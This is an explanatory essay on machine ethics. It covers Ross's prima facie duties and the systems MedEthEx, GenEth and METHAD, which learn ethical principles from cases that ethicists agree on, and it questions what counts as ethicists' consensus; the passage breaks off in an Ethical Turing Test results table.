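# Ethicists' disagreement as a limit on learning ethics from the cases they agree on

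## Background: moral duties, ethicists and learning from cases

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that choose acceptably when their choices affect people. One approach uses the method by which engineers train software to recognise tumours or junk mail. Ethicists give verdicts on a set of cases, a program searches for a rule that fits those verdicts, and a machine applies the rule to cases no ethicist has considered. The builders of the systems discussed here train them on cases ethicists agree about, but there are many others on which ethicists disagree.

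A hospital case shows what such a program would have to learn. A forty-year-old woman is bleeding from a stomach ulcer. A transfusion would almost certainly save her life, and without one she will probably die within the day. She is lucid, understands what the doctor has told her, and refuses the blood because her religion forbids it. When she came in, the doctor promised not to transfuse her against her will. Most ethicists would say that the doctor must respect her refusal, and the law in many countries requires it. It is harder to say why, since saving a life is surely something a doctor ought to do.

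### Duties that can give way

A theory with one supreme duty would settle the case quickly. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) rejected two such theories. Kant held that the duty to keep a promise admits no exception for relieving distress, so the woman's doctor would have to keep the promise whatever the consequences. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and saving a life does a great deal of good. Ross thought that neither view matches how people reason. They think a promise binds them because they made it, but they also think it right to miss an appointment with a friend to help accident victims.

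Ross's alternative was the prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. He apologised for the Latin, which suggests a first appearance that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas he meant something real. The doctor's promise is a fact about the situation, and it counts in favour of withholding the blood even if something else counts for more. A duty does not vanish when another outweighs it. Skelton (2024) notes in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Ross held that a person who rightly breaks a promise still has to make it up somehow to the person who relied on it.

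Ross offered a list of seven of these duties, "without claiming completeness or finality for it": fidelity (keeping promises, not lying), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence (improving the condition of others), self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not injuring others). Later in the book he folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which leaves the five basic duties listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010).

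In Ross's theory, what a person ought to do in the end, the "duty proper", is whichever available act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Colorado, illustrates this with numbers. Keeping the appointment scores +5 for fidelity and −100 for beneficence, a total of −95, while stopping at the accident scores −5 and +100, a total of +95. The numbers are the lecturer's, as Ross supplied none. In a passage that the slides quote, he wrote that he could see "no general rules" for comparing the stringency of these duties. He cited Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception, and added that this perception is "highly fallible" and the only guide there is.

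Ross thought some duties generally weigh more than others, though he gave no rule for weighing them. He held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, since people do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. Fidelity also normally comes before beneficence. In a particular case, however, the usually lighter duty can still prevail. David McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, describes this as a midway position between absolute rules and leaving everything to the particular case.

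In Ross's best-known example, keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, who has been promised nothing. Ross thought that hardly anyone would feel bound to break the promise for one extra unit, and that only a much greater gap would justify doing so. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the good they produce, can answer that a broken promise also damages trust, so the true totals favour keeping it. Ross replied that if we raise B's benefit until it slightly more than covers that damage too, the promise still seems to bind. So a promise has weight apart from the good that keeping it produces. But Ross did not say whether the gap must reach 100 units or 5,000, and he doubted that anyone could measure good so exactly. His theory leaves open the relative weight of two duties, that is, how much fulfilment of one it takes to outweigh a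 given loss on the other.

Critics have treated this as a serious gap. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a theory which cannot explain how to weigh its principles by reasonable ethical criteria is "but half a conception", because it leaves the weighing outside rational discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in response Ross's remark that loyalty to the facts is worth more than "a hastily reached simplicity". That is a fair reply to someone who wants a tidier theory, but it is less help to a doctor with a bleeding patient and no help to an engineer.

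For most people, the woman's case is settled by the fact that the body and the life are hers, which nothing on Ross's list quite captures. A list from medical ethics does include this consideration. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: respect for autonomy (a person's right to make her own informed choices), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice (here, a fair distribution of benefits and burdens). Clinicians around the world now learn some version of the four. Autonomy counts against transfusing the woman, and beneficence counts in favour. Non-maleficence counts on both sides, since forcing a needle into an unwilling patient is an injury and standing by while she bleeds looks like one too. Justice matters little in this case unless blood is scarce.

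Beauchamp and Childress took from Ross the idea that each principle binds only prima facie, and they declined to rank the four, so they inherited his difficulty. If the woman is feverish and cannot repeat back what the doctor told her, her refusal reflects less of her own judgement, and at some degree of fever treating her becomes the better choice. The four principles identify what the doctor has to weigh, but they do not determine what that degree is.

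### Who the ethicists are

People have to do the weighing, and the word "ethicist" covers several who do it for different purposes.

A clinical ethics consultant advises hospital staff, patients and families on ethical questions in particular cases. The scoping review *Clinical ethics consultations* (2022) describes one service in which the consultant, a physician with a fellowship in clinical ethics, answered 102 requests from other doctors. Each time, the consultant saw the patient, spoke to the people involved, made a recommendation and wrote a formal report in the medical record. Many consultants also review hospital policy and teach; the American survey *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* (2023) counted all three activities as the work of the profession.

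Under the American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultations*, ethics consultants act as advisers and educators, not decision-makers. Nobody has to accept their recommendations, though a physician who departs from them should explain why. A 1997 report behind that guidance distinguishes clarifying an issue in general, helping people who cannot see what to do about a particular patient, and negotiating between sides already in conflict, such as a team that thinks resuscitation futile and a family that insists on it. When people are unsure what to do about a patient, the consultant should, according to the report, make clear "the range of possible ethical courses of action", which may include more than one.

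Ethics consultants come from philosophy, religion, medicine and law, and hospitals differ over which background suits the job. In interviews at the Gemelli hospital in Italy for *The VALUE Study* (2026), five participants expressed an explicit view on the consultant's profession. Three wanted a physician, and the other two would accept a non-physician with enough clinical expertise. Five people is a very small sample, but anyone choosing whose verdicts to collect faces the same question.

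Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine, biology and health policy. Some also consult on wards, but most of their work is research, teaching and advice to governments or professional bodies, and it deals with kinds of case more than with single patients. A consultant would find out whether the woman who refuses blood understands the risk and whether a relative has been pressuring her. A bioethicist might ask what test of understanding hospitals should apply to every patient who refuses.

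Moral philosophers ask more abstract questions, such as what makes acts right at all and why a person's consent should have the force it does. Their cases are often imaginary, and they stipulate every fact so that they can vary one feature while holding the others fixed, as in Ross's case of 1,000 and 1,001 units. A philosopher can spend a career on such questions without ever having to make a same-day recommendation. One person may belong to all three groups.

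These differences affect what a verdict means. A philosopher's verdict concerns a case whose facts are all given, whereas a consultant's depends on what the patient said that morning. Consultants also do more than give verdicts. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (2017), a literature review, includes a study by McClimans and colleagues, who interviewed 19 experts in the United States about what an ethics service is for. The twelve objectives they found include mediation, counselling, managing the moral distress of staff and improving the moral quality of decisions. They do not include naming the one right action, at least in those words, though that is what a training set needs.

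### Learning a rule from cases

Supervised learning is machine learning in which a program learns from answers that people supply. To build a program that tells malignant moles from harmless ones, engineers collect thousands of photographs and label each one "malignant" or "harmless". The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers then test the resulting rule on photographs not used in training. In machine ethics, a description of a moral case replaces the photograph. It might record how far each action open to the doctor satisfies or violates each duty. The label is the ethicists' verdict, which in the woman's case is "accept the refusal". The system's learned principle is the general rule it infers from labelled cases and applies to new ones.

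If doctors disagree about a photograph of a mole, they can have the mole cut out and examined under a microscope. Ross thought that ethics has no equivalent test. Natural scientists can check what educated people believe against what the senses show, but in his view "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". When two convictions clash, we can only ask which stands up better to reflection. On this view, an ethical label rests only on the judgement of whoever gave it, so anyone who wants reliable labels has an obvious reason to prefer verdicts that many careful people share.

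In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson side with Ross against theories that rest on a single absolute duty. They argue that such theories have exceptions, and that prima facie duties can combine a concern for consequences with other kinds of obligation. But defenders of prima facie duties never supplied a principle for deciding between duties that conflict. The Andersons propose to infer one from cases where ethicists agree about the correct action. In one of their cases, a patient refuses medication, and a care robot has to either tell a supervisor or respect the refusal. If ethicists give clear verdicts on enough such cases, the verdicts may reveal how much harm it takes to outweigh how much autonomy, even though no ethicist could have stated the rule beforehand.

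They expect to find many such cases, though they admit that consensus may be missing for some domains and actions. They argue that hard issues attract discussion, as disasters attract headlines, while settled ones go unmentioned, so ethicists seem to disagree more than they do. This argument has some merit, since nobody writes a journal article arguing that surgeons should not operate drunk. Surveys of ethicists provide some evidence of how far it holds.

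Ross's views only partly support the Andersons' approach. They write that defenders of his theory find it "intuitively obvious" in particular cases which duty should prevail. Ross clearly thought some cases were easy, including the roadside accident, but he insisted that a verdict on a particular act is never more than a considered opinion. He reserved certainty for the general principles. He thought people reach those principles through cases. They see that keeping one promise is prima facie right, then another, and come to grasp that promise-keeping as such counts in an act's favour, much as a child who has counted matches and balls comes to see that two and two make four. On this account, one can learn from cases that a duty exists. The Andersons add that one can also learn from them how much it weighs against other duties.

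There might be general rules for weighing conflicting duties, even though Ross doubted it. He wrote only that he could see none, and people can follow a pattern for years without being able to describe it. Perhaps ethicists weigh autonomy against harm in a consistent way, and a program can find the pattern in their verdicts.

A system trained only on cases that ethicists agree on would learn from a selected part of what they think. An agreed case is one on which the consulted ethicists give the same verdict, and a contested case is one on which informed ethicists give different verdicts. Selection for agreement means training on the agreed cases and leaving out the contested ones. Would a rule learned from the agreed cases represent the weight that duties really have, or only the common ground of the people who answered? And what does the system lose without the contested cases?

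## How a principle is learned from agreed cases

### MedEthEx

In 2006 the Andersons and Chris Armen published MedEthEx, one of the first programs to learn a moral rule this way. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommends, and the worker can either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx used three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Each action had a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction of the duty, with 0 if the duty was not involved.

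Within those limits the dilemma has 18 possible cases. The builders trained the program on four of them, and it learned the principle that a health care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The builders report that this principle also gave the right answer in the 14 cases left out of training.

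Four cases can be enough because the duties come in degrees. If it is right to challenge a patient's half-understood refusal when refusing would cause mild harm, it is surely right to challenge it when the harm would be severe. A verdict on one case also applies to any case that has more of whatever favoured the verdict and is otherwise the same. If an ethicist picks the borderline cases well, the program can infer the verdicts on most of the others.

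Under the principle, the doctor should accept the woman's refusal of a blood transfusion, however much she stands to lose, because her refusal is fully autonomous. If she is feverish and confused, the doctor should talk to her again but not force a transfusion. Somebody first has to decide whether the fever has made her refusal less than fully autonomous, because the program takes that judgement as an input. The principle doesn't settle how feverish she has to be, which Beauchamp and Childress also left open.

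MedEthEx also dealt with a fairly uncontroversial kind of dilemma. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that many other hospital dilemmas are much more controversial than an informed refusal by a patient with full capacity.

### How GenEth describes a case

The Andersons chose MedEthEx's duties and its scale in advance, and they later acknowledged that this biased what the program could learn. Their next system, GenEth, starts with no duties and builds its list from cases that an ethicist enters one at a time. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates this with a car that can take control from its driver if the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

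GenEth represents a moral case in whole numbers. It describes each action by its features, which are whatever matters ethically about it, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A positive number measures how much an action has a feature, and a negative number measures how much it lacks it. Each feature has a duty either to maximise it, as with respect for autonomy, or to minimise it, as with harm. GenEth represents an action as a tuple, an ordered list of numbers that record how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. It treats two actions with the same list as ethically the same.

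The driving example has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case, a driver keeps wandering in and out of her lane on an empty road. The duty scores, in the order above, are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) if the car takes control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) if it leaves her in control. The ethicists judge that the car should take over.

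GenEth next subtracts the rejected action's score on each duty from the preferred action's score. The results, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), are called duty differentials, and they show how much more or less the preferred action satisfies each duty. Here taking control scores 2 higher on staying in lane, 2 lower on autonomy, and the same on the other three duties. The program stores this list as a positive case, an example of one action being preferable to another. It also reverses the subtraction to get a negative case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), an example of what the principle must not approve.

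The Andersons give six driving cases. The numbers in the table are the differentials in favour of the preferred action.

| Case | Preferred action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver wanders in and out of the lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
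| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Driver starts to brake for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| Driver speeds heavily for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The ethicist, in conversation with GenEth, scores how far each action fulfils each duty. For example, a wandering driver scores −1 for lane-keeping, and heavy speeding scores −2. GenEth then learns how the duties trade off.

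### How GenEth finds the principle

The principle GenEth looks for is a test that takes two actions, a and b, and returns "true" if a is ethically preferable to b. It has this form, where Δd₁ is the differential on the first duty, Δd₂ the differential on the second, and so on, and each v is a lower bound:

a is preferable to b if
(Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ)
or (another set of lower bounds)
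or (another), and so on.

In GenEth, an action passes if its differentials meet every bound in at least one set. In the Colorado lecture slides, by contrast, the scores for fidelity and beneficence are added to give a total. A large gain on one duty in GenEth cannot make up for missing a bound on another in the same set, though the gain may let the action pass under a different set. Anderson and Anderson chose this form because they had proved, in their work on MedEthEx, that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding the results could not capture how the duties interact.

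GenEth finds the bounds using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule true of all the positive examples and false of all the negative ones. It starts with the most permissive rule possible and tightens it only as much as needed to fit the cases.

Suppose the ethicist has entered only the case of the driver who moves into a clear lane. Three duties are involved so far (collision, lane and autonomy), so the positive case has differentials of (0, 0, 2) and the negative case has (0, 0, −2). Each score runs from −1 to 1, so a differential can run from −2 to 2. GenEth sets every bound to its minimum, (−2, −2, −2), and both cases pass. It then raises the bounds until the negative case fails, which happens when the autonomy bound moves from −2 to −1. The positive case still passes. The first principle is therefore (−2, −2, −1), which can be shortened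 to "autonomy differential of at least −1" because the other two bounds exclude nothing.

The learned principle is ethically odd because an action can pass while respecting the driver's autonomy slightly less than the alternative does. But one case provides no basis for a stricter principle, and the Andersons call the program's rulings on untested cases provisional.

Now the ethicist adds the wandering driver, (0, 2, −2), with its negative, (0, −2, 2). GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2) with two positive and two negative cases. An autonomy bound of −1 excludes (0, 0, −2), as before, and a lane bound of −1 excludes (0, −2, 2). The bounds are now (−2, −1, −1), and the driver who moves into a clear lane still passes. The wandering driver does not, because taking control from her means a loss of 2 on autonomy and the bound allows a loss of only 1.

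GenEth cannot lower that bound again without letting a negative case back in, so it opens a second set at (−2, −2, −2) and raises the lane bound. At 0 the negative case (0, 0, −2) would still pass, so the bound has to go to 1. The second set is (−2, 1, −2), which the wandering driver passes and both negative cases fail. From the two cases together GenEth has learned that one action is preferable to another if

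- it does at least 1 better on staying in lane, or
- it does no more than 1 worse on staying in lane and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

The drive to the hospital changes nothing, because the principle already gives the right verdict there, even though the case brings in the duties about speed and harm. The hay bale does change something. The ethicist needs wider scales to describe it, from −2 to 2 for collision and for harm, and GenEth needs a third set of bounds. After all six cases the principle has five parts. One action is preferable to another if

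1. it does at least 1 better on staying in lane, or
2. it does at least 1 better on preventing collisions, or
3. it does at least 1 better on preventing harm, or
4. it does at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing harm, or
5. it does no more than 1 worse on any of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

This principle is consistent because it gives the labelled verdict in every training case. For example, the driver who speeds for no reason satisfies the part about speed limits, and the driver who moves into a clear lane satisfies the last part. (The paper's list of matches mistakenly swaps these two.) The Andersons summarize the principle as common sense, saying that lane-keeping matters, that the car should avoid collisions and harm, and that it should stop people speeding unless they may be doing it to save a life.

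The principle fits all six training cases but can still fail on a new one. Imagine a driver who swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. If the car took control and steered back, it might do 2 better on staying in lane, 2 worse on autonomy and 4 worse on preventing harm than if it left her in control. Steering back is preferable under the principle, because doing better on staying in lane is sufficient by itself. But leaving her in control is also preferable, because doing better on preventing harm is sufficient by itself. The principle therefore gives the car no reason to spare the child, though no ethicist would hesitate over this case. It fails because none of the six cases sets lane-keeping against preventing harm, and adding one that does would correct it. Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would face, and they expect further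 cases to refine the result.

The training cases also explain why autonomy counts for so little in the principle. A gain of 1 on lane-keeping is sufficient by itself, but a gain in autonomy never is. In four of the six cases, something else outweighs the driver's autonomy. In the hospital case, autonomy and preventing harm both support the preferred action, and in the clear-lane case no duty opposes autonomy. The same algorithm would have produced a different principle from six cases in which drivers were entitled to make small mistakes without the car stepping in.

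Inductive logic programming suits ethics because it can work with a handful of agreed cases, which are scarce, and because people can inspect the principle it produces. If the car takes over from a driver, it can show which part of the principle applied and which training case that part came from, so a passenger who objects can dispute something specific. The Andersons compared the program with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and found that the rule from a tree covered fewer new cases and was harder to understand.

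They used GenEth in three domains besides driving (reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, and search and rescue) and compared its answers with those of ethicists in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) then used the approach in a robot that cares for older people, first in simulation and then in a physical machine. Such a system uses the principle to compare its possible actions and takes the one that ranks highest.

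### What GenEth does with contradictory verdicts

GenEth uses contradictions to identify the duties and scales the ethicist needs. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. When GenEth finds two such cases with opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to change one of the verdicts, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen the scale of a feature they share.

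Anderson and Anderson's earlier paper, *GENETH*, applies the procedure to the dilemma of whether a reminder system should notify a supervisor when a patient refuses medication.

In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the right action is to notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. The ethicist enters "benefit" as the relevant feature. Because not notifying lacks this benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the program adopts a duty to maximise benefit. Nothing now favours not notifying, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature that could make it right. She answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy, then goes back and scores autonomy in the first case too.

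The third case produces a real contradiction. This time the medicine would bring considerable benefit by clearing up debilitating symptoms, and the right action is to notify. But on a scale from −1 to 1 a considerable benefit gets the same score as a small one. The case has exactly the same numbers as the one about comfort and the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolves this by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to 2. Notifying is now 4 better on benefit when the symptoms are debilitating and 2 better when only comfort is at stake, and in both cases it is 2 worse on autonomy. GenEth produces a new principle, under which notifying is preferable if

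- it does at least 1 better on minimising harm, or
- it does at least 3 better on benefit, or
- it does no more than 1 worse on harm, no more than 3 worse on benefit and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

The second part contains the relative weight that Ross's theory left open. The ethicist judged that a benefit of 4 outweighs a loss of 2 on autonomy and that a benefit of 2 does not, but GenEth set the bound at 3. It did so because 3 is the lowest whole number that excludes the comfort case, and the program always selects the most permissive rule that fits. If a later case has a benefit of exactly 3, the system will notify the supervisor, although no ethicist has judged a case like it. A more cautious program could set the bound at 4 and match every verdict equally well.

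In another case, the medicine again offers only a small benefit, but the patient gives no response rather than refusing it. The ethicist thinks the supervisor should be notified. This contradicts the case of the patient who preferred to go without the extra comfort, which has the same numbers but where the right action was to leave the matter alone. A wider scale would not resolve the contradiction, because the benefit is the same in both cases. The difference is that this patient is not interacting with the system. The ethicist therefore adds "interaction" as a feature, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. The principle gains another part, which makes notifying preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on interaction.

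This is a sensible way to get an ethicist to spell out reasons she has been using without stating them. But GenEth detects only that two verdicts clash, and the ethicist decides what the difference between the cases is. An ethicist who was merely inconsistent could almost always find some feature that separates two cases. GenEth cannot distinguish a good distinction from a convenient one, so it would build her inconsistency into the principle as a new duty.

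### METHAD

Meier and his colleagues in Munich wanted a program that could advise on a much wider range of cases than MedEthEx could. They doubted that logical rules would work. Clinical cases involve many interacting factors, so the rules would become long and convoluted, and rules that are either true or false are poorly suited to matters of degree. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether a proposed treatment should go ahead.

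METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, others represent beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy (the team left justice out), and one gives the recommendation. A user answers questions on 20 parameters, which cover how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life and how likely that is, what risks the patient is willing to take, whether she has the capacity to decide, how well an advance directive fits the situation, and how well a relative knows her wishes. The user therefore enters probability directly, whereas GenEth's principle does not include it because the Andersons left it to other parts of a system.

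Each node takes the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplies each value by the weight of its connection and adds the results. If a node receives values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on through connections with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, its new value is

S(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …),

where S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Weights can be negative: an expected loss in quality of life lowers the value of the non-maleficence node. The nodes keep updating one another until the network settles. The recommendation is then a number from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly for it.

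The team's ethicists advised on which nodes the map should have and which to connect, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. Such an algorithm starts with many random sets of weights. It runs the map with each set, keeps the sets whose recommendations come closest to the labels, and combines them into a new generation, with an occasional random change. It stops when performance reaches a chosen level or no longer improves. The labels came from casebooks and, where a casebook gave no solution, from the team's own ethicists.

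Meier and colleagues had 69 cases. They also made altered versions of cases, changing one parameter at a time, so that their program, METHAD, could learn which facts made a difference. They trained it on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and ten training runs per split. When they counted any output of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat, METHAD matched the labels in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Performance varied considerably with the type of case.

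| Type of case | Number of cases | Matched in training | Matched in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
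| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

We can learn almost nothing from the 27%, because there were only three cases on mental health. The overall 75% is also hard to judge, since a program that always recommended treatment would have scored well too if most of the labels favoured treatment. If altered versions of one case were used in both training and testing, the test was easier than it looks. Scoring outputs as yes or no can also mislead in either direction. An output of 0.45 against a label of 0.6 counts as an error, though it is only 0.15 away, while 0.55 against a label of 1 counts as a success, though it is 0.45 away. METHAD's output was on average 0.11 away from the label in training and 0.23 away in testing. The team presented METHAD as a proof of concept and said that it would need hundreds more cases.

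The most instructive problem arose with competent patients who refuse a treatment that would greatly benefit them. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, which is close to the case of the woman with the bleeding ulcer. For these patients, METHAD's output in favour of treatment was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. If the label is close to 0, an error at the top of that range changes the recommendation from respecting the refusal to treating the patient against her will.

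The team traced this to the training data. In many of the cases, a treatment was likely to bring a much longer life of good quality with few side effects, and the label strongly favoured going ahead. The program learned that pattern well but apparently had trouble learning that a competent refusal can override it. This is unsurprising because the map adds contributions together. Autonomy can stop a highly beneficial treatment only if its connections are strong enough to outweigh the benefit, and few of the training cases required them to be. To fix this, the team added variations of cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. In one of their examples, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, and METHAD's output at first rises steeply towards treating, then falls back to a recommendation to respect the refusal.

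GenEth could not have made this error with a case it had trained on. It has to reproduce every label, so a single competent refusal is enough to force a change in the bounds, and repeating that case would have no further effect. METHAD fits the labels as closely as it can overall, so it can get a few cases somewhat wrong in order to fit the others better. The number of cases of each kind therefore matters. When the team added cases in which autonomy prevails, they raised the weight of autonomy in the program, although no ethicist had changed her mind. A casebook includes a case because it is useful for teaching, so how often a type of case appears there is a poor guide to how much a duty should weigh.

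### Work since 2025

Some recent research builds directly on these systems. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) cites MedEthEx as a forerunner that derived its rules from bioethicists' intuitions about training cases. It handles conflicts between the four principles by weighting the arguments for and against an action. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also cites MedEthEx, and covers how to specify ethical decision models and check that they behave as intended.

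Other projects use large language models, whose training text includes a great deal of moral discussion. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a user supplies general principles and a planning problem, and a language model drafts specific ethical rules. The user corrects and ranks the rules before the system makes a plan, so their relative weights come from the user rather than from ethicists' verdicts on cases. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) combines language models with formal logics and tests them on moral conflicts, including a patient who refuses treatment and 13 scenarios about euthanasia. It states that it makes no moral claim about how anyone should judge these cases. Because it studies how well the systems reason, it can include subjects that a builder looking for agreed cases would probably avoid.

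Researchers are also testing the moral advice of language models that nobody trained as ethics advisers. *MedConstBench* (2026) gives models medical dilemmas, either with one of three written "constitutions" that differ in ethical emphasis or with no constitution. A panel of other models grades each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compares people's answers with those of language models on cases about patient autonomy. Both projects use cases to test models that already have some way of weighing the principles, whereas MedEthEx and GenEth had no way of weighing them until ethicists supplied the verdicts.

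The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, still describes their method in four steps: consensus, abstraction, integration and deployment. Finding the features, balancing the duties and building the machine all depend on first having agreed cases.

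## What counts as agreement among ethicists

Whether a case counts as agreed depends on whom the builders consult, how many ethicists they ask, and what question those ethicists answer.

### Five ways to get a label

Suppose an engineer needs a label for the case of the bleeding woman who refuses blood. She could require unanimity, describing the case to ten ethicists separately and using it only if all ten would accept the refusal. She could require only a majority, six of the ten. She could ask the one ethicist on her project what his colleagues would say, or look up the answer in a textbook. Or she could ask someone who knows hospital ethics committees to predict what a committee would decide.

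People use the word "consensus" for all five, but only the first two involve counting verdicts. An ethicist who reports what his colleagues think may well be right, particularly about a lucid adult's refusal, but if he is wrong, the engineer will not find out. A textbook answer is its author's view. It may reflect settled opinion, or the author may have picked the case because students argue about it.

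A committee reaches its decision through discussion, and a member can go along with it without thinking it the best answer. Some ethics teams avoid giving an answer at all. In *Core competencies for ethics consultations*, a news report on an attempt to update the field's standards, the bioethicist Anita Tarzian describes a model in which consultants bring the people involved together, make sure everyone is heard, and help them work out "an ethically justifiable action to take", without telling anyone what the right answer is. The model is controversial, but a team that follows it tries not to make the decision that a forecast would predict.

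All five methods would probably give the lucid woman's case the same label. If she were feverish and only half understood the doctor, they could easily give different ones. A textbook author might pick a side where ten ethicists would split six to four, and a committee might send someone back to talk to her.

### Agreeing on what to do and agreeing on why

Ethicists may agree on what to do in a case but disagree about why. One might accept the woman's refusal because the body is hers, another because the doctor promised, and a third because forcing a needle into her would injure her. If the doctor had promised nothing, the second ethicist would have to reconsider and might no longer agree with the others.

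Anderson and Anderson distinguish three sources of disagreement. Ethicists may see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or give them different relative weights. They can disagree in any of these ways and still reach the same verdict. In GenEth's medication cases, a benefit of 4 justified notifying a supervisor against the patient's wishes and a benefit of 2 did not. Someone who would start notifying at 3 and someone who would wait until 4 would both give those two verdicts, even though they disagree about how much weight autonomy should have.

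In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) want cases in which ethicists agree on the ethically relevant features as well as the verdict, and they list "consensus cases" among the requirements of their method. But their program, GenEth, also needs the degree to which each feature is present, and for that it relies on the ethicist who is talking to the program.

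Learning ethics from cases does not require ethicists to share a moral theory. The German project described in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* correctly starts from the premise that neither the public nor philosophers agree on moral principles, but people who disagree on principles can still agree on a case. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian can both want a care robot to call a nurse for a patient in distress, and a builder who needs only that verdict does not have to resolve their other disagreements.

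To learn how deeply ethicists agree, a builder would have to collect more than their verdicts. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) suggests one way, with a dataset of 196 dilemmas with expert opinions, each opinion divided into five parts, including the key factors, the theoretical perspectives and the proposed resolution. The researchers did this to compare language models with experts, but the same division would show whether two ethicists who propose the same resolution had the same factors in mind.

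Ethicists can also agree on which actions are acceptable without agreeing on which is best. *Acute clinical ethics consultation*, in the Medical Journal of Australia, reports that a consultation can help avoid unacceptable practices even when genuine consensus is impossible. A committee might rule out transfusing the woman by force and still split over whether the doctor should raise the subject again. Ruling out force is useful to the people on the ward. GenEth could use that judgment but not the unresolved question, because each of its cases needs one action that is preferable to another.

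### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson write that a consensus of ethicists should determine which action is preferable in each training case. They don't describe polling ethicists on those cases, so the labels seem to rest on the project ethicist's view of what other ethicists would say. That view is surely often correct, since it is hard to imagine, for example, an ethicist who would put a driver's autonomy ahead of preventing the car from running someone over.

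The Andersons consulted other ethicists after GenEth had produced its principles. They used an Ethical Turing Test, adapted from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge whether a machine can think by comparing its answers with a person's. Their version compares the action a machine selects in a dilemma with the action an ethicist selects. The machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match, but the Andersons don't specify the number.

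The test had 28 multiple-choice questions covering GenEth's four domains. Seventeen were training cases and 11 were new. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases plus two others, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and one about a driver who brakes for a hay bale, with no mention of a vehicle behind. Five ethicists took the test, including the project's own ethicist, presumably Susan Anderson, the philosopher of the pair.

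| Ethicist | Answers matching GenEth | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Outside ethicist A | 25 of 28 | 89% |
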